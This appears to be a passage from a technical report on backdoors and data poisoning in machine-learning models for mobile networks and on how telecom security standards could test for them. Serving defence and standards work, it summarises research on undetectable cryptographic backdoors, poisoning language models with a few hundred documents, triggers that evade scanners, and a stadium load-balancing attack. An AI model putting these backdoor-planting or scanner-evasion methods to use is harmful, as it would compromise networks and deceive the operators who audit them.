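If one input in a million triggers a backdoor, a million tests have a 63% chance of finding it. If only one in a billion does, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance. A 95% chance would then require about three billion tests, which would take more than a month at 1,000 tests per second. The attacker chooses which inputs trigger the backdoor and can make them rarer with little effort.

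If a million random tests never activate a backdoor, the tester can be 95% confident that any trigger appears in fewer than about three in a million inputs of the same kind. That might be reassuring about accidental faults, but an attacker can put the trigger in an input deliberately.

The calculation also makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes the tester would recognise the backdoor when it was triggered. A load-balancing model makes ordinary mistakes. If it picks a poor cell 2% of the time, a million tests will produce about 20,000 poor choices, and the one caused by a backdoor may look like the rest.

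### What cryptographers have proved

A tester could search for the trigger more cleverly, or inspect the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that both can fail when the attacker trained the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company plants a backdoor that approves any applicant who makes a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the amount, and then charges applicants to use it.

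The paper's most general result applies when a tester can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. The company can add a backdoor to any model by making it check whether the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only on inputs that pass this check. To find such an input, the tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without the key.

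A stronger result covers a tester who also sees the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses. To distinguish the tampered model from an honest one, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a simpler technique than training a deep network, and prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They leave other popular training methods as an open question.

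These proofs imply that a standard can't sensibly state "the model shall contain no backdoor" and rely on a laboratory to certify it, at least if the vendor might be dishonest or an attacker might control the vendor's training system. They don't imply that most backdoors are undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the training correctly. This means considerably more work for the company, and it requires a standard training algorithm, which 3GPP has declined to specify. The customer could instead add random noise to every input to disrupt a delicate trigger, but would need to know how much the trigger changes an input. Too much noise would ruin the model's normal predictions.

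Someone who can only contribute training data has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels, the answers attached to training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails too.

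Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each case, the attacker and defender trained the same model on equal amounts of data. When the secret rule was learnable and the attacker used 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both sides did no better than guessing.

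However, the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. A laboratory testing a new product has none, although scanning tools can sometimes generate them. After an attack, an operator that had stored its model's inputs might have enough examples to work out the trigger and check its other sites. A standard could require operators to keep their models' inputs for a fixed period, and an auditor could easily check that they had.

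### Attacks on network models

In 2022, the year of SA3's note on poisoning, two research groups examined attacks on machine learning in mobile networks. In *Wild Networks*, Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues considered an attacker who has an ordinary subscription, uses only a phone and never breaks into the network. They attacked six published prototypes, which did jobs such as assigning phones to network slices and predicting signal quality. The attacks worked during both training and use. They did less damage than attacks by someone with inside access, but were easier to carry out. The researchers used public data because they could not obtain 5G equipment that ran machine learning.

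In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) sorted O-RAN attackers by what they can access and what they know, built a tool for rating the risks, and demonstrated an attack on a model that steers phones between cells. A test specification would need a similar list of attacker types, because "resists poisoning" has no definite meaning until someone defines what the attacker can do.

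*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment that extended to a working network. The researchers built a framework called MalO-RAN and used it to backdoor an xApp that ran on O-RAN's faster controller and divided radio capacity among three slices. They trained the xApp on data from seven base stations and 42 phones, recorded over 73 hours on Colosseum, a laboratory system that imitates a mobile network with real radios. They acted as a vendor or training company that controls the whole training process. The backdoor was meant to starve the broadband slice of capacity whenever the trigger appeared.

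In a comparison of two published attack methods, one almost never worked, and the other's success depended heavily on how much of the training data the attacker altered.

| Share of training data altered | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 3% |
| 1% | about 91% |
| 10% | about 91% |
| 25% | about 1% |

Lacava and colleagues aren't sure why the attack failed at 25%. One possibility they suggest is that the heavily poisoned model always chose the harmful action, with or without the trigger, and so would have been too poor to deploy. A test laboratory that tried only the largest share of poisoned data, assuming it was the worst case, would pass the product even though an attacker who altered far less data would succeed nine times in ten.

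In the live test, the xApp behaved normally for about 20 seconds. When the researchers sent the trigger, the xApp cut the broadband slice from about 30 blocks of radio capacity to 3, and the phone's download speed fell by 87% on average.

The experiment also shows a weakness in tests that replay recorded traffic. One trigger combined two plausible-looking readings, neither of which occurred in the 35.5 million recorded observations. If a tester had drawn inputs only from those records, *p* would have been zero and no number of tests would have found the backdoor. Another trigger used impossible readings, such as a negative download speed, and worked equally well. A product that rejected impossible values would have blocked it, and a tester could check in minutes whether a product rejects them.

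The 87% isn't a forecast for the stadium, because the modified handsets can send false reports but don't control the training. The evidence is stronger for the risk that an operator buys a model from a company it can't fully trust.

### How much false data an attack needs

A poisoning test has to specify how much false data the tester adds. The outcome clauses in the stadium example set this amount as a percentage of reports or phones, which could be the wrong measure for some models.

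*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoning the training data of language models. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

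The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

Such a model could pass a test with 0.00001% false data and still be vulnerable to a few hundred false documents. But the finding may not apply to a load-balancing model. In the stadium example, ten modified phones among 90 honest ones raised the average rating from 40 to 46. Among 900 honest ones, they would raise it only to 40.7, so the share matters a great deal for that simple model. A careful test would vary both the number of false reports and their share.

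Souly and colleagues studied simple backdoors and did not test whether they would survive the further training that developers use to make a language model helpful and safe. In a related experiment, extra training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. A tester should therefore examine the version that customers will run, because later training may weaken a backdoor, or add one if the data is poisoned.

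Training also involves chance, so two laboratories could retrain the same model and get different results. The researchers trained each configuration three times with different random starting points. A standard would have to specify the number of repetitions and whether the product must pass every one or only pass on average.

### Scanners and attackers who adapt

Backdoor scanners try to find a planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. Recent scanners do well on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find. Most published results concern language models, and a scanner that searches for a suspicious phrase would need substantial changes to work on a model that reads signal strengths.

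BAIT, for instance, looks for outputs that a language model is unusually ready to produce. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, reports that BAIT scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.61 for competing methods, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.98 means that, given one poisoned and one clean model picked at random, BAIT will rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 98% of the time. The triggers in these tests were words or sentences. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT, under its recommended settings, missed a backdoor triggered by the length of the input.

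Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training examples. It lets a model generate text freely and searches the output for fragments of poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to settle the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

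The scanner also depends on the trigger appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Other tools inspect each input while the model is running. *LoRAScan* (2026), which works on small add-ons that adapt a language model to a task, rejected 98.5% of triggered inputs and accepted 96.6% of clean ones across a set of known attacks. Real triggers are rare, so most of the inputs such a tool rejected in practice would be clean. If a network model handled a million clean inputs a day, a tool with the same accuracy would reject about 34,000 of them, and an operator would probably switch the tool off.

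Scanners have the most difficulty with attackers who know how they work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a method that reads a trigger word directly from a model's weights without running the model. When attackers tried to avoid the layers it examines, the method recovered the trigger in 12 of 14 models where those layers were left untouched and in 10 of 12 where they were retrained on clean data. When an attacker went further in disguising those layers, it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models, and the disguise did not make the attack less effective. The weights still held traces of the trigger, so a better scanner might find it, but attackers might then learn to hide it again.

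Attackers could practise evading any scanner that a standard named, as they could with a published filter, so a laboratory would need several scanners and would have to keep some of them secret. The laboratory could also mix the vendor's model with models known to be poisoned or clean, to measure how well the scanners were working that day. Vendors would then reasonably object that they couldn't predict the result. A pass would still show only that these scanners had found nothing.

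### A defence that comes with a proof

Certified defences avoid this contest by limiting what any attacker can achieve with a given amount of false data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced one of the simplest of these defences, for models that choose between categories. The method divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each group and takes a vote among the models.

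Suppose an operator trains 250 models in this way to choose a destination for phones leaving a crowded cell. A fixed rule assigns each report to one group based on the report's own content, so adding a report doesn't move the others. In one situation, 150 models vote for a large neighbouring cell and 100 for the small cell near the stadium.

Each false report enters one group and can corrupt only the model trained on that group. At worst, that model switches its vote from the large cell to the small one, which cuts the lead by two. The lead is 50, so the attacker needs 25 switches to produce a tie at 125 votes each. Ignoring ties, the choice therefore survives any 25 added or removed reports. In general, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the choice survives (*a* − *b*)/2 such changes. Altering a report counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in two different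 groups, so the choice survives any 12 alterations.

The proof holds whatever the false reports contain and whatever the attacker knows, so even an attacker who has read the standard and the source code can do no more than the limit allows. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

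The stadium attack would still exceed this limit, because ten phones sending ten ratings each produce 100 false reports and the certificate covers only 25. But the operator could assign reports to groups by phone instead. All the reports from one phone would then go to the same model, so ten phones could corrupt at most ten models, however many reports they sent. The same 50-vote lead would now protect against 25 phones. The operator would have to identify phones reliably, which a network can usually do through their subscriptions.

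Such a certificate would allow a standard to include a precise requirement, such as "In at least 80% of test situations, false reports from any 25 phones shall not change the selected cell." A tester could check this without inventing an attack, by examining the rule that assigns phones to groups, retraining a few of the 250 models to confirm that each used only its own group, and counting the votes. The clause is worded as an outcome requirement, but few techniques can supply this kind of proof, so in practice it would push vendors towards voting models.

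The clause would also need a minimum accuracy, because a useless model that always chose the same cell would win every vote by 250 to 0 and receive a perfect certificate.

The technique's main drawback is reduced accuracy. With a million reports and 250 groups, each model learns from only 4,000 reports. Using more groups limits the influence of each false report, but gives every model less data and makes the models more likely to disagree. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are easy to classify by computer, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the figure was nine. A model for network traffic might do better or worse, and a standards body would need trials on real traffic to set a reasonable number.

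Another drawback is the computing load, because the equipment has to store 250 models and run all of them for every decision. A management system that updates its predictions every few minutes could probably do this in time, but a controller that has to react within a second might not. Later researchers have improved the tradeoff between accuracy and protection. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training example in several models according to a fixed pattern, which can strengthen the certificate but requires more training.

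A standard would need to state the proof's limits. It holds only if each model can be influenced only by false data in its own group. If all 250 models started from the same pre-trained component, one backdoor in that component could corrupt every vote. The proof also doesn't cover a vendor that tampers with the training software, or false measurements that arrive after training.

### What testers could check

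*Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (Bui, Trinh and Kim, 2025) proposes calling a network secure if its performance stays above a set minimum under any attack. This is a sensible goal for engineers, and it would suit a standard that specifies results and leaves the technique to implementers. But a laboratory can't try every attack, so the requirement has to name the attacks to test or rely on a proof that covers a class of them.

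The candidate requirements below and their figures are invented. None requires a model to be free of backdoors, because no test could establish that. A standard could combine several of these requirements.

| Candidate requirement | Test | What a pass would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The product shall load a model only if an approved signer has signed all its files. | Change, remove and swap files, then try an unapproved key and an outdated version. | The product refuses altered, unapproved and outdated models. |
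| The vendor shall record how it converted a signed model into the version that runs. | Repeat the conversion and compare hashes. | The running version came from the signed one, which may itself contain a backdoor. |
| The product shall reject measurements outside their possible range. | Send impossible values. | Impossible values can't serve as a trigger, but unusual ones still can. |
| The model shall choose a suitable cell in 98% of cases. | Run a million inputs drawn from realistic traffic. | The model works in ordinary conditions. A rare trigger could remain. |
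| False reports shall not move a load prediction by more than 10%. | Retrain with several numbers and shares of false reports, and repeat each run. | The model resists the attacks in the test, at the levels tried. |
| The model shall pass a backdoor scan. | Run several scanners on the model, mixed with known poisoned and clean ones. | The scanners found no backdoor of the kinds they can detect. |
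| The operator shall keep the model's inputs for 90 days. | Request the inputs behind randomly chosen decisions. | Investigators would have evidence after an attack. |
| False reports from any 25 phones shall leave the selected cell unchanged in 80% of test situations, at a stated accuracy. | Check how the system groups phones, retrain some of the models and count the votes. | In those situations, no false training data from up to 25 phones can change the choice. |

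## How telecom security assurance depends on written requirements

A test helps an operator only if someone competent runs it on real equipment and reports the result. The GSM Association (GSMA), which represents mobile operators, maintains a system for this called the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). SA3, 3GPP's security group, writes tests for the equipment that 3GPP standardises and publishes them in Security Assurance Specifications (SCASs). One SCAS contains general tests for all network products, and others each cover a single type, such as base stations. Ericsson describes security assurance as verifying that the mechanisms in the standards work as intended in real networks. On that description, someone has to specify a mechanism before anyone can verify it.

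### From a requirement to a report

Access tokens are an example of how security assurance works when a requirement exists. One function in the 5G core needs a token before it can use another's services, so a function that accepted forged or expired tokens would let intruders in.

1. In TS 33.501, the 5G security specification, 3GPP states that a function "shall" verify each token. The function checks that the signature is genuine, that the token is addressed to it, that the token covers the requested operation and that it has not expired.
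2. In TR 33.926, its catalogue of threats to network equipment, 3GPP lists incorrect verification of tokens as a threat. The catalogue obliges nobody, but it gives the reason for the test.
3. SA3 wrote a test case for TS 33.117, the general SCAS. In the version that 3GPP (2025) issued in March of that year, the tester holds the directory's signing key and can therefore make tokens with exactly one fault. The tester sends a request with no token, then tokens with a bad signature, the wrong recipient, the wrong operation and a past expiry date. Four more cases apply to products that support optional fields. The product must reject every request.
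4. A laboratory runs the test on one release of a vendor's product and saves a recording of the traffic as evidence.
5. The laboratory writes an evaluation report, detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and hands it to the vendor. The vendor can then show it to operators and regulators.

Under GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), a vendor must pass an audit of how it develops and maintains its products before a laboratory evaluates them. The vendor designs its own processes, signs a statement that they meet GSMA's requirements and demonstrates them to independent auditors. If it misses a single requirement, it fails the audit. The laboratory later examines evidence that the vendor used the audited processes to build the product being tested. GSMA considers a report meaningful to an operator only if it covers both this evidence and the product tests.

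Operators also have to trust the laboratory, especially since the vendor normally chooses and pays it. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022) relied on accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for test laboratories. Under the 2025 framework, whoever runs a scheme decides whether to authorise laboratories by accreditation or other suitable means.

An accredited laboratory works from a list of documents. The published scope of Umlaut Communications, a laboratory in Aachen, gives each document's number and version, including the January 2026 version of a 3GPP SCAS. The list also has a place for in-house methods, so a laboratory could in principle devise its own poisoning test and seek accreditation for it. But the product tests in a NESAS evaluation come from SCASs that GSMA has adopted, so they would not include the laboratory's own test.

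Operators can see which documents a laboratory used to test a product. atsec's *Telecommunication Industry* page, which lists the laboratory's NESAS evaluations, shows that it tested an Ericsson base station, release 25.Q1, in July 2025 against TS 33.117 and TS 33.511, the SCAS for base stations. An operator can look up every test in those two documents. If neither contains a test for poisoned training data, the base station can pass without any protection against it.

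### Following a model down the same chain

The most obvious place for a model test is TS 33.521, the SCAS for the NWDAF, the 5G core function that trains and runs models. The Release 18 edition, ETSI's *5G; 5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024), is 11 pages long. Thirteen of its clauses each contain only a sentence stating that there are no NWDAF-specific additions to the general tests.

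SA3 added only two things for the NWDAF. One is a privacy test, in which the tester opens an account, retrieves analytics and checks that they don't reveal a subscriber's permanent identifier. The other is a list of protocols for fuzz testing, which sends a product malformed messages to see whether it crashes. Neither checks a model, its training data or the quality of its predictions. A fuzz-tested interface would still accept the reports in the stadium attack because they are well-formed.

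SA3 has kept working on this SCAS. In October 2025, Moran told the group in *LS to SA3 re SCAS Improvements* (2025) that GSMA had reviewed 3GPP's existing SCASs and found that some could be improved. The following month, Huawei and HiSilicon drafted 3GPP's *Corrections to 33.521 based on GSMA NESASG feedbacks* (2025), which describes the privacy test as incomplete or unclear and proposes more precise steps that a machine could carry out. The draft adds nothing on models. A missing test is harder for reviewers to spot than a vague one because there is no text to correct.

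The token test in TS 33.117 covers one aspect of model security, which is access. It applies to every core function that offers services over the standard interfaces, including an NWDAF that supplies models, so a laboratory can confirm that the NWDAF refuses a request with an invalid token. Access is also the topic on which companies agreed most readily in SA3's studies.

SA3 can write a test without a requirement in another specification, so TS 33.501 does not fully explain the missing test. For many of the general tests in TS 33.117, SA3 gives the source of the requirement as "industry best practice". The NWDAF privacy test had only "TBA" as its source until the 2025 draft proposed "industry best practice" there too. SA3 could add a requirement on models to TS 33.521 in the same way if its members agreed on one.

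They would also have to agree on a test. GSMA's *NESAS Security Assurance Specification Development Requirements* (2023) calls for requirements that laboratories can apply in practice and judge consistently. Inspecting how many ratings the model accepts from one phone would probably qualify, but a bare duty to "withstand adversarial attacks" probably would not.

### What the software integrity test reaches

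File integrity has better coverage. In TS 33.117, 3GPP requires a product to verify its software package by cryptographic means, such as a digital signature, when somebody installs or upgrades it. The product must keep a list of authorised sources and refuse tampered software. The tester gets a valid package and an invalid one from the vendor and confirms that the product installs only the valid one. The tester also checks that only authorised people can start an installation or change the list of sources.

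3GPP doesn't mention models in this clause, but the signature on the package protects any model inside it. The product only has to check the signature at installation and upgrade, so someone with access to the equipment could alter the model file afterwards.

Another clause of TS 33.117 appears to close that gap, but its only test concerns passwords. The clause requires products to protect files "needed for the functionality" against manipulation, and suggests checksums or cryptographic methods. A load-balancing product surely needs its load-balancing model, so the clause should cover the model file. In the test, however, the tester only changes a password several times and checks that the product stores each one as a proper hash. A vendor could leave its model file unprotected, break the written requirement and still pass.

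For virtualised products, which run as software on shared computers, 3GPP's *Catalogue of security requirements and related test cases for virtualized network product* adds a requirement to verify the software image, both when the operator loads it into its systems and when the system starts a copy. These checks cover a model that the vendor builds into the image, but not one that the product downloads afterwards.

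In the 5G core, models are normally delivered later. In 3GPP's *Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, the part of the NWDAF that makes predictions fetches trained models from the part that trains them. It is unclear whether such a model counts as a "software package". A laboratory might apply the package test to it, but a vendor could object that a file of numbers is data and that fetching it is not an upgrade. 3GPP could settle this by adding one sentence that says whether the term includes models.

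Retraining widens the gap between the model in use and what was tested. Under the same procedure, the training function can respond to a request for a model by training it further. As with O-RAN's signed applications, the vendor's signature on the package cannot cover the result. GSMA ties each evaluation to one release of a product and asks for an up-to-date evaluation when a new release appears. It defines a release as a version made available for deployment, which suggests a vendor's software version rather than a model retrained by an operator. On that reading, the model could change daily without requiring a new evaluation.

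| What needs protection | Requirement in the general or NWDAF SCAS | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model shipped in the software package | verify the package at installation and upgrade | yes |
| Model file stored on the product | protect files needed for the product to work | passwords only |
| Model delivered separately | unclear, because 3GPP does not say whether a model is software | only if the laboratory treats it as a package |
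| Model retrained in the network | none on the training, though the stored file falls under the second row | none |
| Training data | none against false but well-formed measurements | none |

3GPP has a requirement for stored model files but no matching test. These two SCASs contain neither a requirement nor a test for a model's training or behaviour.

### Contracts, audits and O-RAN

An operator can write its own security requirements into a contract, so assurance is possible even without a 3GPP requirement. Large buyers may have plenty of practice at this. Ericsson's *Product Security and Privacy Requirements for Suppliers* (2025), for instance, runs to 12 pages, although part of it is advice, such as that suppliers "should consider" outside frameworks for secure software development. An operator could draw up similar terms for models and name a laboratory to check them.

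An operator that paid for its own evaluation would get real assurance, but other operators would not. GSMA designed NESAS so that a laboratory tests a product once and every customer can use the report. It also expects the common baseline to shorten contracts, because buyers and vendors have fewer requirements to negotiate. Neither benefit applies to requirements the baseline leaves out.

Vendor audits can cover some things that product tests miss. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2022), an earlier edition of the audit requirements, includes a requirement on sourcing third-party components. An auditor could reasonably use it to ask where a vendor obtained a pre-trained model and who checked it. The scheme is still active, and NCC Group (2026) announced in June that it had renewed its status as a NESAS auditor. But auditors also assess vendors against written requirements,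 and a vendor that had never considered poisoned data might satisfy all of them. GSMA accepts that nobody can guarantee that network equipment has no backdoors.

NESAS also excludes network design, operating procedures and the maintenance of installed equipment, which GSMA leaves to the operator. An auditor and a laboratory may have examined the software an operator uses to retrain a model, but neither has seen the operator's retraining process.

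The O-RAN Alliance has come closest to filling the gap. Besides the rule on signed applications, its mandatory requirements include AI security entries such as "model integrity" and "data poisoning prevention". Its security group arrived at these in 2024 by working through two published lists of attacks on machine learning, and added 39 threats to its threat model as a result. Some entries name techniques, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on simulated attacks so that it learns to resist them.

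This shows that a telecom standards body can require protection against poisoning without first standardising the algorithms. It is less clear that anyone can test that protection, because the entry on poisoning does not specify which attacks to try or how much damage to tolerate. The O-RAN Alliance wrote in March 2025 that it had revised many of its security tests, including those for xApps, but it listed no revised tests specifically for machine learning. It had begun designing an assurance programme in September 2024 and hoped to publish a first version in 2025. At that point, O-RAN had a requirement on poisoning but no finished programme for checking it, so an operator that wanted evidence would still have had to arrange its own test.

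### National rules in the UK, the EU and India

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 puts the main duty on operators, who must identify and reduce the risk of security compromises. The Act defines these to include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. A poisoned load-balancing model fits that definition, whether or not the Act's drafters considered AI. Regulations from 2022 add specific duties, including some about suppliers and testing, and a code of practice explains how larger operators can meet them. An operator that departs from the code does not automatically break the law, but the regulator, Ofcom, must take the code into account and can ask for an explanation. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its turnover. The government must report at least every five years on how well the Act works, and the first report was due by November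 2026.

A duty this broad gives an operator a strong reason to ask its vendor about poisoning, but it doesn't specify what a laboratory should measure. Two careful operators could demand different evidence, and Ofcom would have to judge each case individually. A written test would make that judgement easier, though an operator might then treat the test as its whole duty.

Certification schemes, by contrast, specify the tests but cover little else. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, for example, runs a national scheme based on NESAS and approves SCASs one at a time. atsec's *BSI NESAS CCS-GI Scheme Updates* reports the approval of five more, including the one for virtualised products. A government certificate has more authority than a laboratory report, but if both are based on the same SCAS, neither adds a test for machine-learning models.

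The EU's planned 5G certification scheme could inherit this limit. In 2021 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to prepare the scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, and the GSMA adjusted NESAS after comparing it with that law (GSMA, 2023). Certification under the Act is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory. If the EU scheme adopts NESAS and its SCASs unchanged, a European certificate will confirm that a product checks its software package but won't cover how its model was trained. Separate duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act might fill part of the gap.

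India's National Centre for Communication Security writes the Indian Telecom Security Assurance Requirements. Where the government has made certification compulsory for a product, vendors must have it tested against these requirements in a designated laboratory. The requirements for 5G equipment draw heavily on 3GPP's SCASs, so if TS 33.521 included a test for models, India could adopt it with little extra work. India could also write its own test without waiting for SA3, but vendors would then face a requirement that applied in only one country.

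### One incident under three standards

Suppose a vendor's load-balancing software passes its NESAS evaluation in March. In August the operator retrains the model on reports from its own subscribers, including ten false ratings from each of the ten modified handsets in the stadium example. The software takes the median of all the ratings, so its estimate of the small cell's reception jumps from 40 to 100. On the night of a match, the network steers the crowd's phones to that cell and thousands of people lose service. The regulator asks the operator to explain.

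The vendor signed its package, the laboratory's report was accurate and nobody tampered with the stored file. The standard determines whether anyone should have caught the problem. The table uses the invented clauses from the earlier comparison. The outcome clause limits the error to 10% when 10% of phones send up to ten false ratings each, and it applies again after every retraining. The method clause limits the model to one rating per phone.

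| | Standard is silent | Standard sets an outcome | Standard names a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to test for false ratings | nobody | the laboratory before release, and the operator after each retraining | the laboratory before release |
| What would have happened in March | the software passes | the software fails, because its estimate rises from 40 to 100 | the software fails, because it uses all ten ratings |
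| Who holds the evidence | the operator may have kept the reports, and the vendor knows how the software treats them | the laboratory has its results, and the operator has a record of each retest | the laboratory has a record that the corrected software ignores extra ratings |
| Who answers to a regulator such as Ofcom | the operator | the operator, which can produce both sets of results | the operator, which can show that it bought a conforming product |

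The operator answers to the regulator in every case, because UK law places the security duty on the company that runs the network. The vendor answers to the operator under their contract. If neither the standard nor the contract requires model integrity, the operator has little basis for a claim against a vendor that passed every test it was asked to pass. If the standard includes the requirement and the contract requires conformity to the standard, the operator has a specific promise to enforce.

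Under either clause, the vendor would have had to correct the software before the operator bought it. If each phone had been limited to one rating, the median would have stayed at 40 and the crowd would have gone elsewhere.

The method clause also suits the way NESAS works. The limit is part of the training software, so it survives retraining, and the laboratory's result remains valid as long as the operator runs that release with the limit switched on. A result under the outcome clause depends on the data, so it may hold less well after retraining. The outcome clause therefore needs the operator to test again, but NESAS cannot compel operators to do this, so a contract or national law would have to impose the duty.

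A quieter cell would expose a weakness in both clauses. Suppose only ten honest phones and the ten modified ones report on it. Even at one rating per phone, half the ratings are 40 and half are 100, so the median is 70. The corrected software still meets the method clause, and it can also pass the operator's retest, because the retest adds a small share of false ratings to the operator's existing data. If that data is already poisoned, the retest starts from the wrong estimate and measures only how much worse the estimate gets.

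The operator could catch this by comparing the new model with the old one before installing it. An estimate that rises from 40 to 70 overnight is worth investigating, even if the cause turns out to be a new antenna. In its 2025 report on AI in telecoms, ETSI similarly notes that operators may need a separate test bed for training and evaluating new models because their networks are critical infrastructure. That text is informative, so it isn't binding, and a test bed is expensive for a small operator. The vendor could build the comparison into its software for every customer, and a laboratory could then check before release that the software raises an alarm when an estimate changes sharply. The operator would still have to decide whether to install the model.

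## What earlier security standards show about optional and mandatory protection

People who would leave model integrity to implementers usually predict that vendors and operators will protect their products without being told to, and that a mandatory technique will become outdated while the standard still requires it. Both predictions have been made before, and the history of telecom and computer security offers evidence on each.

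### How 4G left user data open to tampering

A 4G phone and the network exchange signalling, which sets up and controls the connection, and user data, such as the web pages a subscriber loads. 4G can encrypt both, but it originally provided integrity protection, a check against tampering, only for signalling.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. A 4G phone can encrypt data by combining each bit with a bit from a secret keystream, writing 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the data is 1010 and the keystream is 0110, so the phone sends 1100. An attacker who knows the data but not the keystream can make the network decrypt the message to 1001 instead by flipping its last two bits, which changes it to 1111. The network combines 1111 with 0110 and gets 1001.

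In 2018, Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues exploited this weakness in an attack called aLTEr, described in *Breaking LTE on Layer Two*. They placed a relay between a phone and the network and waited for the phone to look up a website's address. Because they knew which server the phone would ask, they could flip the right bits in the request to redirect it to their own server, which replied with the address of a fake site.

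The attack worked with a commercial phone on a commercial network, but in a laboratory, using a shielding box to keep the connection stable. The researchers thought that politicians and journalists were the most likely victims, and that a properly configured secure website would prevent the redirection. Rupprecht and colleagues later exploited the same gap in an attack called IMP4GT to impersonate a subscriber to the network.

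The remedy is a message authentication code, a short value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes it and rejects the message if the two values differ. Adding this to 4G would have meant changing every device, which the researchers thought was probably infeasible. 3GPP extended the protection to phones on a 4G core in Release 17, according to Ericsson (2022), but by then billions of older devices were in use.

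### From a low-rate option to a mandatory feature

5G had integrity protection for user data from its first version, Release 15, which 3GPP completed in 2018. But manufacturers could choose to support it at full speed or at only 64 kilobits per second, as Ericsson's *A summary of 3GPP Release 16, 5G phase 2* explains. At the lower rate, a one-megabyte web page takes about two minutes to load, so operators couldn't protect ordinary browsing on phones that supported only that rate.

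The operators' own association, GSMA, asked for a stricter rule that would make support for full-rate integrity protection mandatory in all phones that use 5G radio with a 5G core, according to a request quoted in a 3GPP meeting document. In May 2020, Rupprecht warned in *5G release 16 without mandatory full rate integrity protection* that Release 16 was the last chance to add the rule. 3GPP agreed to it about a month later.

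3GPP's new draft rule requires phones to support integrity protection at their maximum data rate, but protecting user data between phone and base station is "optional to use". The operator's core network decides for each session whether to turn the protection on, and the base station must follow that decision. Rupprecht (2020), in *5G with Mandatory Full-Rate Integrity Protection (to support)!*, welcomed the change because operators would no longer have to worry about new phones that couldn't support protection at full speed, and hoped operators would now enable it.

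The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's main protocols, had made the same distinction much earlier. In *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (RFC 3365), Schiller (2002) distinguished features that a product must implement from features that people must use. He accepted that a company might run a protocol on an isolated network, or find that security slowed it down too much, and so should be able to switch security off. But the product had to include the security features, because otherwise nobody could switch them on when they needed them.

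Schiller also rejected the common argument that a protocol meant for a protected environment needs no security. Protocols tend to spread beyond the environments they were designed for, and by the time anyone notices, it is too late to add protection. A load-balancing model designed for one vendor's closed system could also end up in an open network with rApps from several companies.

For model integrity, a rule of this kind might require every load-balancing product to include a limit on ratings per phone, while letting the operator decide whether to enable it. A NESAS laboratory could then check that the limit worked, but not whether the operator had enabled it.

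### What operators switched on

In *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recorded the signalling between a phone and three Chinese operators' networks in Beijing. Together, the operators served hundreds of millions of 5G subscribers. The table shows which protections the networks used.

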